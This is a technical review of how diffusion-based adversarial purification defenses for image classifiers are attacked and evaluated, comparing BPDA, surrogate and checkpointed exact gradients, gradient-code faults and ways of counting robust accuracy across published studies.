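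Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure, which runs for 100 steps, using surrogates of 4, 10 and 20 steps. Twenty steps was the most that fit in their 40 GB of GPU memory. The attack weakened as the surrogate got shorter, and robust accuracy was 16 points higher with 4 steps than with 20. They could compare a surrogate with the exact gradient only on a deterministic, 10-step variant of DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 36.0% with the exact gradient and 36.4% with a 4-step surrogate, a difference well within random variation. This is good evidence for the surrogate method, although a 10-step process without fresh noise is much easier to shorten than DiffPure itself.

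Lengthening the surrogate can weaken the attack, as Lee and Kim found when the defense added noise up to level 200 instead of 100. The structure of the surrogate also matters. Their own defense purifies an image eight times in a row, first with little noise and then with more, for a total of 470 denoising steps. They attacked it with six different surrogates. The three that included some low-noise rounds left about 56% robust accuracy, even though one of them had only seven denoising steps. The three without such rounds left 60% to 63%. Lee and Kim reported the lowest figure, which is sensible when nobody can tell in advance which surrogate will work best.

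### A linear example

Take a purifier that pulls a number toward a clean value $m$ in 100 steps:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 0.01\,\big(x(k) - m\big).$$

Each of the 100 steps has derivative 0.99, so the exact derivative of the whole run is $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. Skipping the defense in the backward pass replaces it with the identity, whose derivative is 1. Shortening it to ten steps, each ten times as large, gives a derivative of $0.9^{10} = 0.349$.

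All three are positive, so PGD would move this number in the same direction with any of them. As with adjoint error, though, a sign can flip when a pixel affects the loss by several routes. Suppose the purifier shrinks one pattern as above and leaves another unchanged, and a pixel contributes −0.8 to the gradient through the shrunken pattern and 0.5 through the other. The exact total is $0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.366 = 0.207$. The table gives the other totals and the compute each method needs for a 100-step defense, assuming a backward pass through the network takes as long as a forward one.

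| Backward pass | Derivative for the shrunken pattern | Total for the pixel | Step graphs held | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with checkpointing | 0.366 | 0.207 | 1 | 300 |
| Identity | 1 | −0.300 | 0 | 100 |
| Ten-step surrogate | 0.349 | 0.221 | 10 | 20 |
| Four-step surrogate | 0.316 | 0.247 | 4 | 8 |

The identity gives the wrong sign, so PGD would change the pixel in the direction that helps the defense. Both surrogates give the correct sign, but they can still fail if the long step overshoots. For example, if a step removes 12% of a pattern, a step ten times as long would remove 120% and reverse it. Diffusion samplers should be less prone to this because they compute each jump from an estimate of the clean image instead of scaling up a small step.

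The ten-step surrogate also keeps ten step graphs in memory, while the exact gradient with checkpointing keeps one. An attacker who can use checkpointing therefore does not save memory by using a surrogate. The surrogate does save time, as Du and colleagues measured.

### One function or two

With a surrogate, the attacker runs the forward and backward passes through the same function. If $S$ is the short process, the attacker gets the true gradient of $L(f(S(x)), y)$, and a small enough step along it raises that loss. The attack transfers to the full defense to the extent that $S$ resembles it. Lee and Kim tested this kind of transfer between DDIM and DDPM, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Attacking one sampler with the other's gradient raised robust accuracy by only two to three points.

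BPDA mixes two functions. It takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image $T(x)$ and applies it at $x$. Write $\ell$ for the classifier's loss, so that the attacker follows the vector field $v(x) = \nabla \ell(T(x))$. The derivative matrix of this field is

$$\nabla^2 \ell\,(T(x))\; \frac{\partial T}{\partial x},$$

where $\nabla^2 \ell$ contains the second derivatives of $\ell$. The gradient of a smooth function always has a symmetric derivative matrix, but this product generally isn't symmetric. In most cases, then, there is no function that BPDA is climbing, and the attack can wander without raising the loss. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that individual steps are not exactly correct and that BPDA often needs more iterations as a result.

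They also found that using the substitute in both passes made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding. When the substitute is the identity, this is the same as attacking the classifier without the defense. A shortened diffusion run approximates the full one much more closely than the identity does, which is probably why Lee and Kim could use theirs in both passes.

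### The joint attack

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, tried to exploit the purifier's output without differentiating it. Their defense, ADP, adds noise to the image and then moves it a few times along the output of a score network $s$, which estimates the direction in which images become more probable. Their joint attack makes the update

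$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_S\Big(x_i + \alpha\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(s(x_i)) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_i), y)\big]\Big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $S$ again the set of images within the limit. Another version replaces $s(x_i)$ with the purifier's full displacement of the image, $T(x_i) - x_i$. Neither contains a derivative of the purifier, and both take the classifier's gradient at the unpurified image. The extra term pushes the image toward where the purifier would take it anyway. Yoon and colleagues reason that the defense will not purify an image whose score is already small, so the attacker's change would survive.

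Athalye and colleagues had pursued the same aim more strictly. They wrote the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, and then differentiated $f(h(z))$ without the defense. They tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generator network can produce, and searched for adversarial examples among the generator's outputs. An ideal Defense-GAN would have left those outputs unchanged, but the real one altered them, so the attackers used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

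With equal weights, the joint attack moves a pixel only where the two signs agree, which may be why it did poorly. Against ADP, the score version left 70.6% robust accuracy and the displacement version 78.4%, compared with 69.7% for BPDA. Without the added noise, both versions left about 81% and BPDA left 77%, but SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by comparing the system's outputs at nearby points, left only 47.6%. A black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a warning sign of masking, and here it shows that the approximate gradients missed many adversarial examples. ADP takes at most eight purification steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Lee and Kim later differentiated through all of them and found half the robust accuracy measured with BPDA.

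### Why evaluators approximate

Memory is the most common reason given for skipping or shortening the defense in the backward pass. Lee and Kim write that repeated denoising calls "often require an impractical amount of memory", and that most diffusion defenses therefore treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. Du and colleagues say that many researchers avoid white-box attacks on iterative purification "due to memory limitations". Checkpointing removes this obstacle for any defense whose individual steps each fit in GPU memory.

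Running time is a more serious objection to the exact gradient. Lee and Kim estimated that an attack that backpropagates through 30 denoising steps, with 200 PGD iterations and 20 random runs per iteration, would take almost ten days on one A100. BPDA needs about a third as many network passes as the checkpointed exact gradient, so an evaluator with a small compute budget might reasonably run BPDA on every image and the exact gradient on a subset.

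Some authors worry that the exact gradient would be useless even if they could compute it. Yoon and colleagues chose BPDA and its variants because repeated passes through a network might obfuscate gradients. This concern is legitimate, but an evaluator can check it by attacking a few images with the exact gradient and again with BPDA.

Finally, some defenses contain operations with no useful derivative, like the rounding in JPEG compression. Hill and colleagues refer to both this problem and computational demands when they cite "computational infeasibility or theoretical impossibility" as the difficulty in differentiating a preprocessing defense. If the energy network is smooth, only the computational demands apply to their own Langevin updates.

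### BPDA in recent defenses

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, propose SSNI, which sets the noise level for each image according to how far it appears to be from clean data. They use BPDA with the identity because backpropagation through a diffusion model is "time-consuming and memory-intensive". They also call the exact gradient of DiffPure "impossible" to calculate because each attack iteration needs 100 network calls, but Kang and colleagues had published their checkpointing algorithm two years earlier.

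They use BPDA but rely mostly on PGD with a surrogate process, using Lee and Kim's step size. They also run AutoAttack, Diff-PGD and an attack named DiffAttack. They credit DiffAttack to a 2024 paper rather than to Kang and colleagues, so it may be a different attack with the same name. DiffPure with SSNI had 48.6% robust accuracy under the surrogate attack and 82.1% under BPDA, so testing with BPDA alone would have greatly overstated its robustness.

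Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, also report results for BPDA alongside PGD and AutoAttack with surrogate gradients. BPDA lowered their defense's accuracy by only three points compared with clean images, while PGD with surrogate gradients lowered it by 33. They concede that their work and earlier work "still face challenges in accurately and quickly calculating gradients".

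*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) tests a purifier with BPDA but does not compare BPDA with a surrogate or exact gradient. The purifier searches near the input for an image that a score network can reconstruct well after noise is added. It makes 232 updates with the Adam optimizer, using fixed random draws that the attacker knows. The researchers ran PGD against the classifier alone, and BPDA with 20 and 200 steps, using three kinds of perturbation limit for the 200-step attack. They used BPDA because they considered the purifier "not readily differentiable", rather than to save memory. The purifier clips values, projects the image back into a permitted region and runs an inner optimization.

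Clipping and projection have derivatives almost everywhere, and the inner optimization is a fixed chain of updates, so the chain rule should still apply for most inputs if the score network is smooth enough. An attacker would have to save the image and Adam's two running averages at each of the 232 updates, which takes about 8.6 MB for one CIFAR-10 picture. Every projection also depends on the original input, so the backward pass would have to add up the input's direct effect on all the updates. This is more work than differentiating DiffPure, and the gradient might be unstable, but the attacker should have enough memory to compute it.

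Hoang and colleagues report 67.9% robust accuracy for PurSAMERE under 200-step BPDA with the 8/255 limit, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure and 37.7% for ADP. They took the last two figures from *ADBM* and list them under BPDA too. But under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured about 81% for DiffPure and 67% for ADP, and Sun and colleagues measured about 82% for DiffPure. The lower figures look much more like the results of attacks that differentiate through the purifier. If so, the comparison uses a weak attack on PurSAMERE and strong attacks on its competitors.

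## How recomputed gradients go wrong, and how to check them

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if every rerun step repeats what the defense did the first time. If the checkpointing code is faulty, an attacker may believe the gradient is exact when it isn't, whereas an attacker who uses BPDA knows the gradient is approximate. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier checkpointed attacks on diffusion purification and reported problems in every implementation. They wrote a module, DiffGrad, to fix them.

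For most of the faults, they measured the damage by computing a gradient with and without the repair. They report the relative error

$$e = \frac{\|\hat g - g\|_2}{\|g\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the repaired gradient and $\hat g$ the faulty one. Each measurement used a single CIFAR-10 image, so the sizes below are only indicative.

### Times that round differently

A denoising network takes the current time as an input because the amount of remaining noise depends on it. The TorchSDE solver converts the starting time to a PyTorch tensor and updates that tensor at every step. A checkpointing program that keeps the time as an ordinary Python number rounds differently, so it reruns the network at slightly different times from those the defense used.

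Kassis and colleagues found that the error was negligible for short runs but exceeded 90% once the starting time reached 0.03, or 30 steps. At 0.1, DiffPure's setting for CIFAR-10, the error was about 100%.

They attribute this to accumulated rounding errors, but these errors alone seem too small to explain it. If the tensor uses 32-bit numbers, a hundred subtractions from 0.1 shift the time by less than $4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is under a thousandth of one step. That would barely change a smooth network's output. The program may contain a threshold that magnifies the difference. For example, if it converts the time to a whole step number, 0.0500000 might become step 50 and 0.0499999 step 49. A test for whether any steps remain could similarly add or drop a step.

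One solution is to use the same type of number in both passes, as DiffGrad does. Another is to save each step's time along with its state, as the ACA method does for adaptive solvers.

### What a 100% error means for an attack

Kassis and colleagues say that a relative error of 100% makes the faulty gradient nearly orthogonal to the correct one. That doesn't follow from the number alone. Let $r$ be the length of the faulty gradient divided by that of the correct one, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Then

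$$e^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta,$$

so $e = 1$ means that $\cos\theta = r/2$. If the two gradients are equally long, the angle is 60 degrees. It comes close to 90 degrees only if the faulty gradient is much shorter, for example 84 degrees at a fifth of the length. If the faulty gradient is twice as long, the angle is zero, and PGD would make exactly the same update with either one. Two orthogonal gradients of equal length would have a relative error of 141%.

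For PGD, the angle matters more than the relative error. As we saw earlier, a step makes a fraction $2p - 1$ of the progress it should, where $p$ measures how well the signs agree. If the components of the two gradients behave like correlated zero-mean Gaussians, this fraction equals $\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees, the attack makes half the progress per step, a serious loss, but the gradient still points somewhat in the right direction.

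### Nondeterministic kernels

Graphics cards often have several routines, or kernels, for the same convolution. These may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. CuDNN, the NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses for convolutions, can use one kernel in the forward run and another in the rerun. With every other fault fixed, Kassis and colleagues measured a relative error of $7.28 \times 10^{-5}$ from this source on DiffPure. Forcing CuDNN to select kernels deterministically reduced the error to exactly zero.

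They argue that such precision matters when gradients are small enough for signs to flip. Under the same Gaussian assumption, an error of this size would flip about one sign in 43,000, or one sign in every 14 CIFAR-10 gradients, so it is unlikely to affect an attack. Deterministic kernels are still useful for debugging, because if a correct rerun matches the original exactly, any difference indicates a fault.

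### Noise that the rerun doesn't repeat

Fresh noise in the rerun causes errors if the program has to reconstruct some of the states, but not if the attacker has stored every state and each step adds its noise at the end.

A defense might take two Euler steps of $dx/dt = -x^3$ with a step size of 0.1, starting at 1, and add noise after each step. The first step gives 0.9, and noise of 0.1 brings it back to 1. Both steps therefore have a derivative of 0.7, and the product of the derivatives is 0.49. If the noise is −0.1 in the rerun, the second step starts at 0.8 and has a derivative of 0.808. The product is then 0.566, which is 15% too large. An attacker who had stored the intermediate state would start the second step at 1 and get 0.49 regardless of the new noise.

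Some guided defenses also use noise inside the step. GDMP, a guided relative of DiffPure, pulls the partly denoised image toward a freshly noised copy of the input. If the pull comes from a squared distance, as on CIFAR-10, its derivatives are constants, so the noise again doesn't affect them. On ImageNet, GDMP uses SSIM, a nonlinear measure of structural similarity, so the derivatives depend on the noise draw and the attacker has to replay it. DiffGrad replays all of the noise, whether or not the defense requires it.

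### Missing guidance paths

In a guided defense, the attacker's image enters the calculation again at every step. Call that image $u$ and write a step as

$$x(k+1) = F_k\big(x(k), u, z(k)\big).$$

The usual backward recursion carries the gradient from state to state and ignores $u$. The complete gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = g_0\,\frac{\partial x(0)}{\partial u} + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_{k+1}\,\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial u}.$$

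The sum contains the guidance paths. Computing them takes little extra memory, because the program can add each term to a running total the size of one image while that step's graph is in memory.

The guidance is usually the gradient of a distance, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. By default, automatic differentiation returns a gradient without recording how it depends on its inputs. A program can therefore include the guidance in the forward run but lose its derivative without raising an error.

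A one-number example shows how much this can matter. Start from random noise $x(0)$ and repeat

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 0.1\,\big(x(k) - u\big)$$

for 30 steps. The output is $0.042\,x(0) + 0.958\,u$, so it follows the attacker's input almost one for one. A program that treats $u$ as a constant inside the step nevertheless reports a derivative of zero.

Kassis and colleagues measured the effect on GDMP with starting times from 0.006 to 0.036. At 0.036, the setting GDMP uses for CIFAR-10, the relative error exceeded $10^4$. They conclude that the incomplete gradient is essentially meaningless, but the error only implies that it was about 10,000 times longer than the complete one. The error doesn't determine the angle between the two gradients, and PGD ignores length. Attacks on the defense give better evidence of whether the direction was wrong.

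### MimicDiffusion

*MimicDiffusion* (Song and Lai, 2023) generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacker's image only as guidance during the middle part of the process. On CIFAR-10, it takes 100 steps and applies guidance in roughly 30 of them. Song and Lai reported 92.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 93.32% accuracy on clean images. The strongest competing defense in their comparison had about 71% robust accuracy.

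An attack that lowers a defense's accuracy by less than one point is suspicious, because it may not have had a useful gradient. Kassis and colleagues argue that the original evaluation had this problem. The image can influence the output only through the guidance, and the evaluation didn't differentiate through it. Checkpointing without the guidance paths would have had the same problem, so memory was not the cause.

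They attacked the defense again with the guidance gradients restored, using 128 random runs both to estimate each gradient and to judge the result.

| Classifier | Original robust accuracy | Every purification correct | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.53% | 4.3% | 27.73% |

The column for every purification counts an image as broken if any one of the 128 runs misclassifies it at any attack step. This is reasonable when an attacker can keep resubmitting an image, but it also counts chance failures. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) purified unattacked images ten times each with DiffPure. On average, 91% of the runs gave the right label, but only 77% of the images were classified correctly in all ten. The majority vote is much less sensitive to chance, so the fall from about 93% to 26% is the better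 measure of what the original evaluation missed.

There is still a puzzle about the restored gradient. Song and Lai guide the process with the sum of absolute differences between two images, whose gradient is a sign function:

$$\nabla_{\hat x}\,\|\hat x - u\|_1 = \mathrm{sign}(\hat x - u).$$

They chose the sign function because a small perturbation of $u$ usually leaves the sign unchanged, which should stop the perturbation from affecting the guidance. But a sign function is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative with respect to $u$ is zero almost everywhere. Their other guidance term, which enlarges both images before comparing them, has the same property. Under the published formulas, even a correct program with second derivatives enabled would therefore return a zero gradient for almost every input.

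Kassis and colleagues blame the disabled second derivatives and do not discuss the sign function. The code they attacked may differ from the formulas, or something other than the strict derivative may have guided the attack. Their result still shows that the defense is vulnerable, because the defense itself misclassified the attacked images, but it is less clear that the attack succeeded because of exact differentiation alone.

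The sign function may also explain part of the original result. In one comparison, Song and Lai found that replacing a squared distance with absolute differences raised robust accuracy from 57% to 89%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 91%. They attribute the gain to the new distance removing the perturbation's influence, but a distance that only hid the gradient from the attack could have produced the same gain.

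Du and colleagues describe a similar problem with energy networks that use LeakyReLU, an activation made of two straight lines. The second derivatives of such a network are zero almost everywhere, so the exact Jacobian of a Langevin step is the identity matrix, and PGD with exact gradients is the same attack as BPDA. They trained a version with a smooth activation to get a more informative gradient, although this changes the defense slightly.

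### Coarse backward steps on fine states

The DiffHammer attack has a different fault. Wang and colleagues say they use Lee and Kim's surrogate process, with steps of 0.01 for the attack and 0.005 for the defense on CIFAR-10, and save intermediate states to obtain accurate gradients. A correct surrogate takes the coarse steps in both the forward and backward passes. When Kassis and colleagues inspected the code in May 2025, they found that it ran forward with the fine steps, stored those states, and then applied the derivatives of coarse steps to them, so the result is not the gradient of either process.

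Kassis and colleagues report a relative error of about 100% when the coarse step is twice the fine one, as in DiffHammer. In the earlier linear example, this mismatch would barely change the gradient, because two fine steps multiply it by $0.99^2 = 0.9801$ and one double step by 0.98. A real denoising network is much less regular, so the mismatch could matter more. But part of the measured error may come from the comparison, because even a correct surrogate takes different steps and visits different states. If the surrogate also used different noise, the two gradients would differ even if the code had no fault.

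The repair is to use the same steps in both passes, either all fine or all coarse.

### Too few random runs

A correct program can still give a poor gradient for a randomized defense if it averages over too few runs. To measure this, Kassis and colleagues calculated 20 separate average gradients for the same image at each number of runs. They then measured the distance from each average to the one furthest from it. The mean of these distances fell until about 64 runs and then seemed to level off. Earlier attacks typically used 10 to 20 runs.

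There is nothing special about 64. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from 10 to 64 cuts it by 60%, and going from 64 to 128 cuts the rest by a further 29%. What matters to PGD is how large the error is compared with the average gradient. Suppose a pixel's true average derivative is a fifth of its standard deviation between runs. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimated sign is correct with these probabilities:

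| Random runs | Probability of the correct sign |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 64 | 95% |
| 128 | 99% |

An average of ten runs is noisy, but it doesn't have the bias that a missing gradient path can cause. PGD also draws new noise at every step, so some of the errors cancel over a hundred steps. Kassis and colleagues recommend ten runs as a practical default for CIFAR-10 and used ten in their main comparison, but they prefer between 64 and 128 for testing new attacks. For ImageNet they suggest eight, the most their card could hold.

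An earlier checkpointed attack on DiffPure computed the full gradient, but *ADBM* criticizes it for using too few attack steps or random runs. Noise can also interfere with APGD, which adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is improving. This is hard to judge from noisy values, which may be one reason Lee and Kim found AutoAttack less effective than PGD with EOT against diffusion purification. But Du and colleagues found little difference between APGD and PGD when both used exact gradients and 20 runs.

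Averaging gradients over more runs might not help if different runs of the defense are vulnerable to different changes. If half of the runs fail when a pixel gets brighter and the other half when it gets darker, the average gradient can be zero however many runs the attacker uses. Wang and colleagues call this a gradient dilemma. DiffHammer is designed to avoid it by giving more weight to runs that share a weakness. Kassis and colleagues dispute the need for this weighting. When they ran DiffHammer's selection method with repaired gradients against DiffPure, the majority-vote result differed from the ordinary attack's by only three images out of 256.

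### Testing a gradient

Comparing states is the test that takes the least computation. During the backward pass, the program reruns each step and checks the output against the next stored state. With deterministic kernels, the two should be identical. Kassis and colleagues checked DiffGrad this way at every step.

Kassis and colleagues describe an exact match between states as confirmation that the gradients are precise, but the states can match even when a derivative is missing. For example, a program that treats the guidance as a constant when differentiating still computes every state correctly. For the guidance paths, they rely on both the state comparison and their derivation of the formula.

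A stronger test is to compute the same gradient with ordinary backpropagation, keeping the whole graph in memory, as Du and colleagues did. Memory usually limits this comparison to short runs, which can miss faults that grow with length. A five-step test would probably have missed the time-rounding error, so it is worth testing several lengths, up to the longest that fits. Many graphics cards could hold the graph of a full DiffPure run on one CIFAR-10 image, which takes roughly 10 GB. The reference calculation also has to keep the second derivatives, or both programs may omit the same path and produce the same wrong gradient.

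Finite differences avoid this problem because they use only the defense's output. The attacker fixes all of the noise, picks a direction $v$ and a small distance $\delta$, and checks whether

$$\frac{L(u + \delta v) - L(u - \delta v)}{2\delta} \approx g \cdot v .$$

For the Euler step $x - 0.1x^3$ at $x = 1$, with $\delta = 0.01$, the left side is 0.69999. This agrees with the exact derivative of 0.7 and rules out the adjoint method's 0.757. Testing each direction takes two forward runs and no computation graph, so the test can cover all of the defense's steps on any GPU that can run the defense. A few random directions are enough to expose a large error.

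The noise has to stay fixed, because the difference between two random runs would otherwise hide the effect of such a small change. Rounding error dominates the result if the distance $\delta$ is too small, and the curvature of the loss dominates if $\delta$ is too large. Single precision may allow only two to four matching digits, so double precision is better if the software supports it.

Repeating the test at several distances can also reveal a gradient that is correct but uninformative. With a sign function, very small changes to the input usually have no effect, which matches its derivative of zero. Changes closer to the attacker's limit may cross a jump and alter the output. The attacker then knows to try a smooth substitute.

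| Fault | State comparison | Full graph | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times round differently | yes | yes, if the run is long enough | yes |
| Kernels differ | yes | barely | no |
| Noise not replayed | yes | if it affects the gradient | if it affects the gradient |
| Guidance path missing | no | only if the reference includes it | yes |
| Coarse steps on fine states | yes | yes | yes, if the error is large enough |
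| Derivative zero almost everywhere | no | no | at larger distances |
| Too few random runs | no | no | no |

To check whether they are averaging gradients over enough random runs, the attacker can compute two averages for the same image with independent noise and measure the cosine $c$ between them. In an image with thousands of values, the random errors of the two averages are usually almost orthogonal, so each average has a cosine of about $\sqrt{c}$ with the true mean gradient. If $c = 0.25$, for example, that cosine is 0.5, and a PGD step makes about half the progress it would make with the true mean gradient. The attacker can increase the number of runs until the gain no longer justifies the extra time.

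## Diffusion purification re-evaluated

At least seven research groups have measured DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 under the same 8/255 limit, using four kinds of gradient. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy in 2022. That beat adversarial training, the main rival approach, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. In Lee and Kim's comparison, the best adversarially trained classifier with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture had 63.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

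### DiffPure on CIFAR-10

The table lists the main evaluations with that classifier. In one, from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Liu and colleagues attacked DiffPure with a checkpointed gradient. The figures are for a single purification of each attacked image unless otherwise noted.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Attack steps | EOT runs | Images | Robust accuracy |
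|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack | adjoint | 100 | 20 | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 512 | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | adjoint | 200 | 20 | 512 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD | 20-step surrogate | 200 | 20 | 512 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack | surrogate | 100 | 20 | 512 | 63.60% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | APGD with an added loss | adjoint, by later accounts | 100 | 20 | 512 | 46.88% |
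| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | AutoAttack | exact | – | – | – | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | AutoAttack | exact | 10 | 128 | 256 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 510 | 80.39% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | APGD | exact | 100 | 20 | 510 | 45.69% (42.75% averaged over 50 purifications) |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD | exact | 100 | 20 | 510 | 43.53% (41.76% averaged over 50 purifications) |

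*ADBM* also used a checkpointed attack and reports 42.2%, close to the figures from Du and colleagues.

Most of the fall in robust accuracy came from abandoning the adjoint method and BPDA. When Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradient with a surrogate, keeping the images, the attack and the number of random runs the same, robust accuracy fell by 27.5 points, about nine tenths of the total fall. Replacing their surrogate with the exact gradient of Du and colleagues lowers it by another 3.3 points.

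The new figures reverse the ranking of DiffPure and adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had also reported, based on adjoint attacks, that DiffPure makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Lee and Kim found the opposite using a defense with only five denoising steps, which let them backpropagate through all of it. Adding purification lowered the robust accuracy of the stronger of their two adversarially trained classifiers from 69.03% to 58.24%. The weaker one fell from 55.32% to 54.02%, which is within random variation.

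### How close the surrogate comes

Kassis and colleagues report that their exact gradient outperforms the surrogate on DiffPure by 0.23 points, but the 48.28% they use for the surrogate is Lee and Kim's mean of 46.84% plus one standard deviation. If they had used the mean, the surrogate attack would have been stronger by 1.2 points. With 256 images in one evaluation and 512 in the other, both differences are too small to be meaningful.

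They also ran attacks with both gradients themselves, on a larger classifier (WideResNet-70-16), and took a majority vote over ten purifications of each image. Robust accuracy was 43.75% with the surrogate gradient and 39.45% with the exact gradient. They say this proves the advantage of exact gradients unequivocally. That claim is too strong for a difference of 11 images out of 256, though the difference is in the expected direction.

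Du and colleagues found a larger gap. On their 510 images, PGD with a surrogate left accuracy at 50.59% when they averaged over 50 purifications, which they describe as 8 points weaker than their own attack. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. However, clean accuracy for a single purification was also lower in the surrogate experiment, at 80.00% compared with 88.82%, which they attribute to the surrogate having fewer denoising steps. Attacking with a surrogate shouldn't affect clean accuracy if the full defense classifies the images. They seem to have tested the attacked images on the shortened process, in which case the two attacks were measured against different defenses. The length of the surrogate matters too. Lee and Kim measured 50.12% with ten steps, almost the same figure.

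Evaluating DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a good surrogate would have overstated its robustness by zero to nine points. With BPDA, the error was more than 35 points.

### An exact gradient that did worse

Liu and colleagues used checkpointing and still measured 62.11%, about 15 points above Lee and Kim's surrogate result. Kassis and colleagues blame faults in the gradient code, like those described in the previous section.

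The choice of attack could explain as much. With the same surrogate gradient, Lee and Kim got 46.84% from PGD but 63.60% from AutoAttack, very close to the result from Liu and colleagues. APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, isn't inherently weak here, since Du and colleagues found it only two points behind PGD. The difference may depend on which image the attack saves. If it saves the first misclassified image, that image may have been misclassified by chance and then be classified correctly after a fresh purification. In an example from Du and colleagues, the loss was much lower at the first misclassification than later in the attack. They avoided the problem by saving the highest-loss image for APGD and the last image for PGD.

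Liu and colleagues also noticed that testing a single purification at the end of an attack inflates the score. Their revised version of AutoAttack lowered DiffPure's score to 56.25%. Kassis and colleagues say this version purifies the final image 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any of the 20 results is misclassified. Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with 20 attack steps, ten random runs per step and their own gradients, and got 30.86%.

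They attribute the whole 25-point difference to the gradients. But the drop from 62.11% to 56.25% is oddly small. In the DiffHammer experiments, accuracy fell by 14 points even on unattacked images when all ten purifications had to be correct, so requiring 20 correct purifications of an attacked image should lower accuracy by far more than six points. The two groups may have counted failures differently.

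### How many purifications count

A randomized defense can classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the score depends on how the evaluator counts. Suppose that each purification of an image fails independently with the same probability. The image then counts as robust with these probabilities:

| Chance that one purification fails | One purification | No failure in ten | At most five failures in ten |
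|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 95% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

Nie et al. and Kang et al. purified each final image once. Wang et al., who developed DiffHammer, counted the defense as broken if any of ten purifications failed at any attack step. They had in mind an attacker who resubmits an image, for example when logging in, until the system blocks further attempts. Kassis et al. point out that spam and phishing filters often allow unlimited retries. They report the same measure alongside a majority vote, which they propose as a better way to run the defense.

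Their results for WideResNet-70-16, with AutoAttack, 100 attack steps and 256 images, are as follows. GDMP is the guided relative of DiffPure.

| Attack | DiffPure, no failure | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, no failure | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Exact gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| Exact gradient with DiffAttack's loss | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
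| Exact gradient with DiffHammer's selection | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The strict count can involve up to 1,000 purifications of an image, ten at each of 100 attack steps, so an image whose purifications fail only 1% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once. Much of the damage attributed to BPDA comes from this way of counting. BPDA appears to break most images under the strict count, yet DiffPure still classifies 72% of them correctly by majority vote. The 17.19% is therefore a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is weak evidence of the gradient's quality.

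Wang and colleagues had measured 36.91% for the ordinary attack under the strict count. They labeled their gradient "full", but it did worse than BPDA did when Kassis and colleagues ran it. This is consistent with the fault in Wang and colleagues' code.

DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 39.45% with a vote over ten purified copies to 47.72% with a vote over 128, even though the attack also averaged its gradients over 128 runs instead of ten. Kassis and colleagues take this as evidence that voting strengthens the defense. Some of the gain probably comes, again, from how successes are counted. The attack stops the first time the vote is wrong, and a vote over ten copies is more likely to be wrong by chance than a vote over 128.

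Du and colleagues finish the attack, save one image, and then classify it by the average output of 50 fresh purifications. Compared with a single purification, averaging raised accuracy from 88.82% to 93.33% on clean images and from 80.39% to 86.08% on images attacked with BPDA. On images attacked with the exact gradient, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.53% to 41.76%. Averaging makes the result an image usually gets the one it nearly always gets. This helps the defense against weak attacks, which leave most images usually classified correctly, but not against strong ones.

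Averaging over purifications doesn't remove the error from testing on few images. In three trials on the same 60 images, single purifications gave 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications, the results ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%. They were still about 15 points above the result for all 510 images.

### Which gradient DiffAttack used

Kang and colleagues present DiffAttack's checkpointing algorithm for both kinds of diffusion defense, those that solve an equation in continuous time, like DiffPure, and those that take a fixed sequence of discrete steps. But both Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues report that DiffAttack used the adjoint method on DiffPure.

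If so, checkpointing had no part in the fall from 70.64% to 46.88% that Kang and colleagues' paper seems to demonstrate. DiffAttack also differed from the original attack by adding a second loss and by continuing to optimize images that the system had already misclassified, to make the misclassification more reliable.

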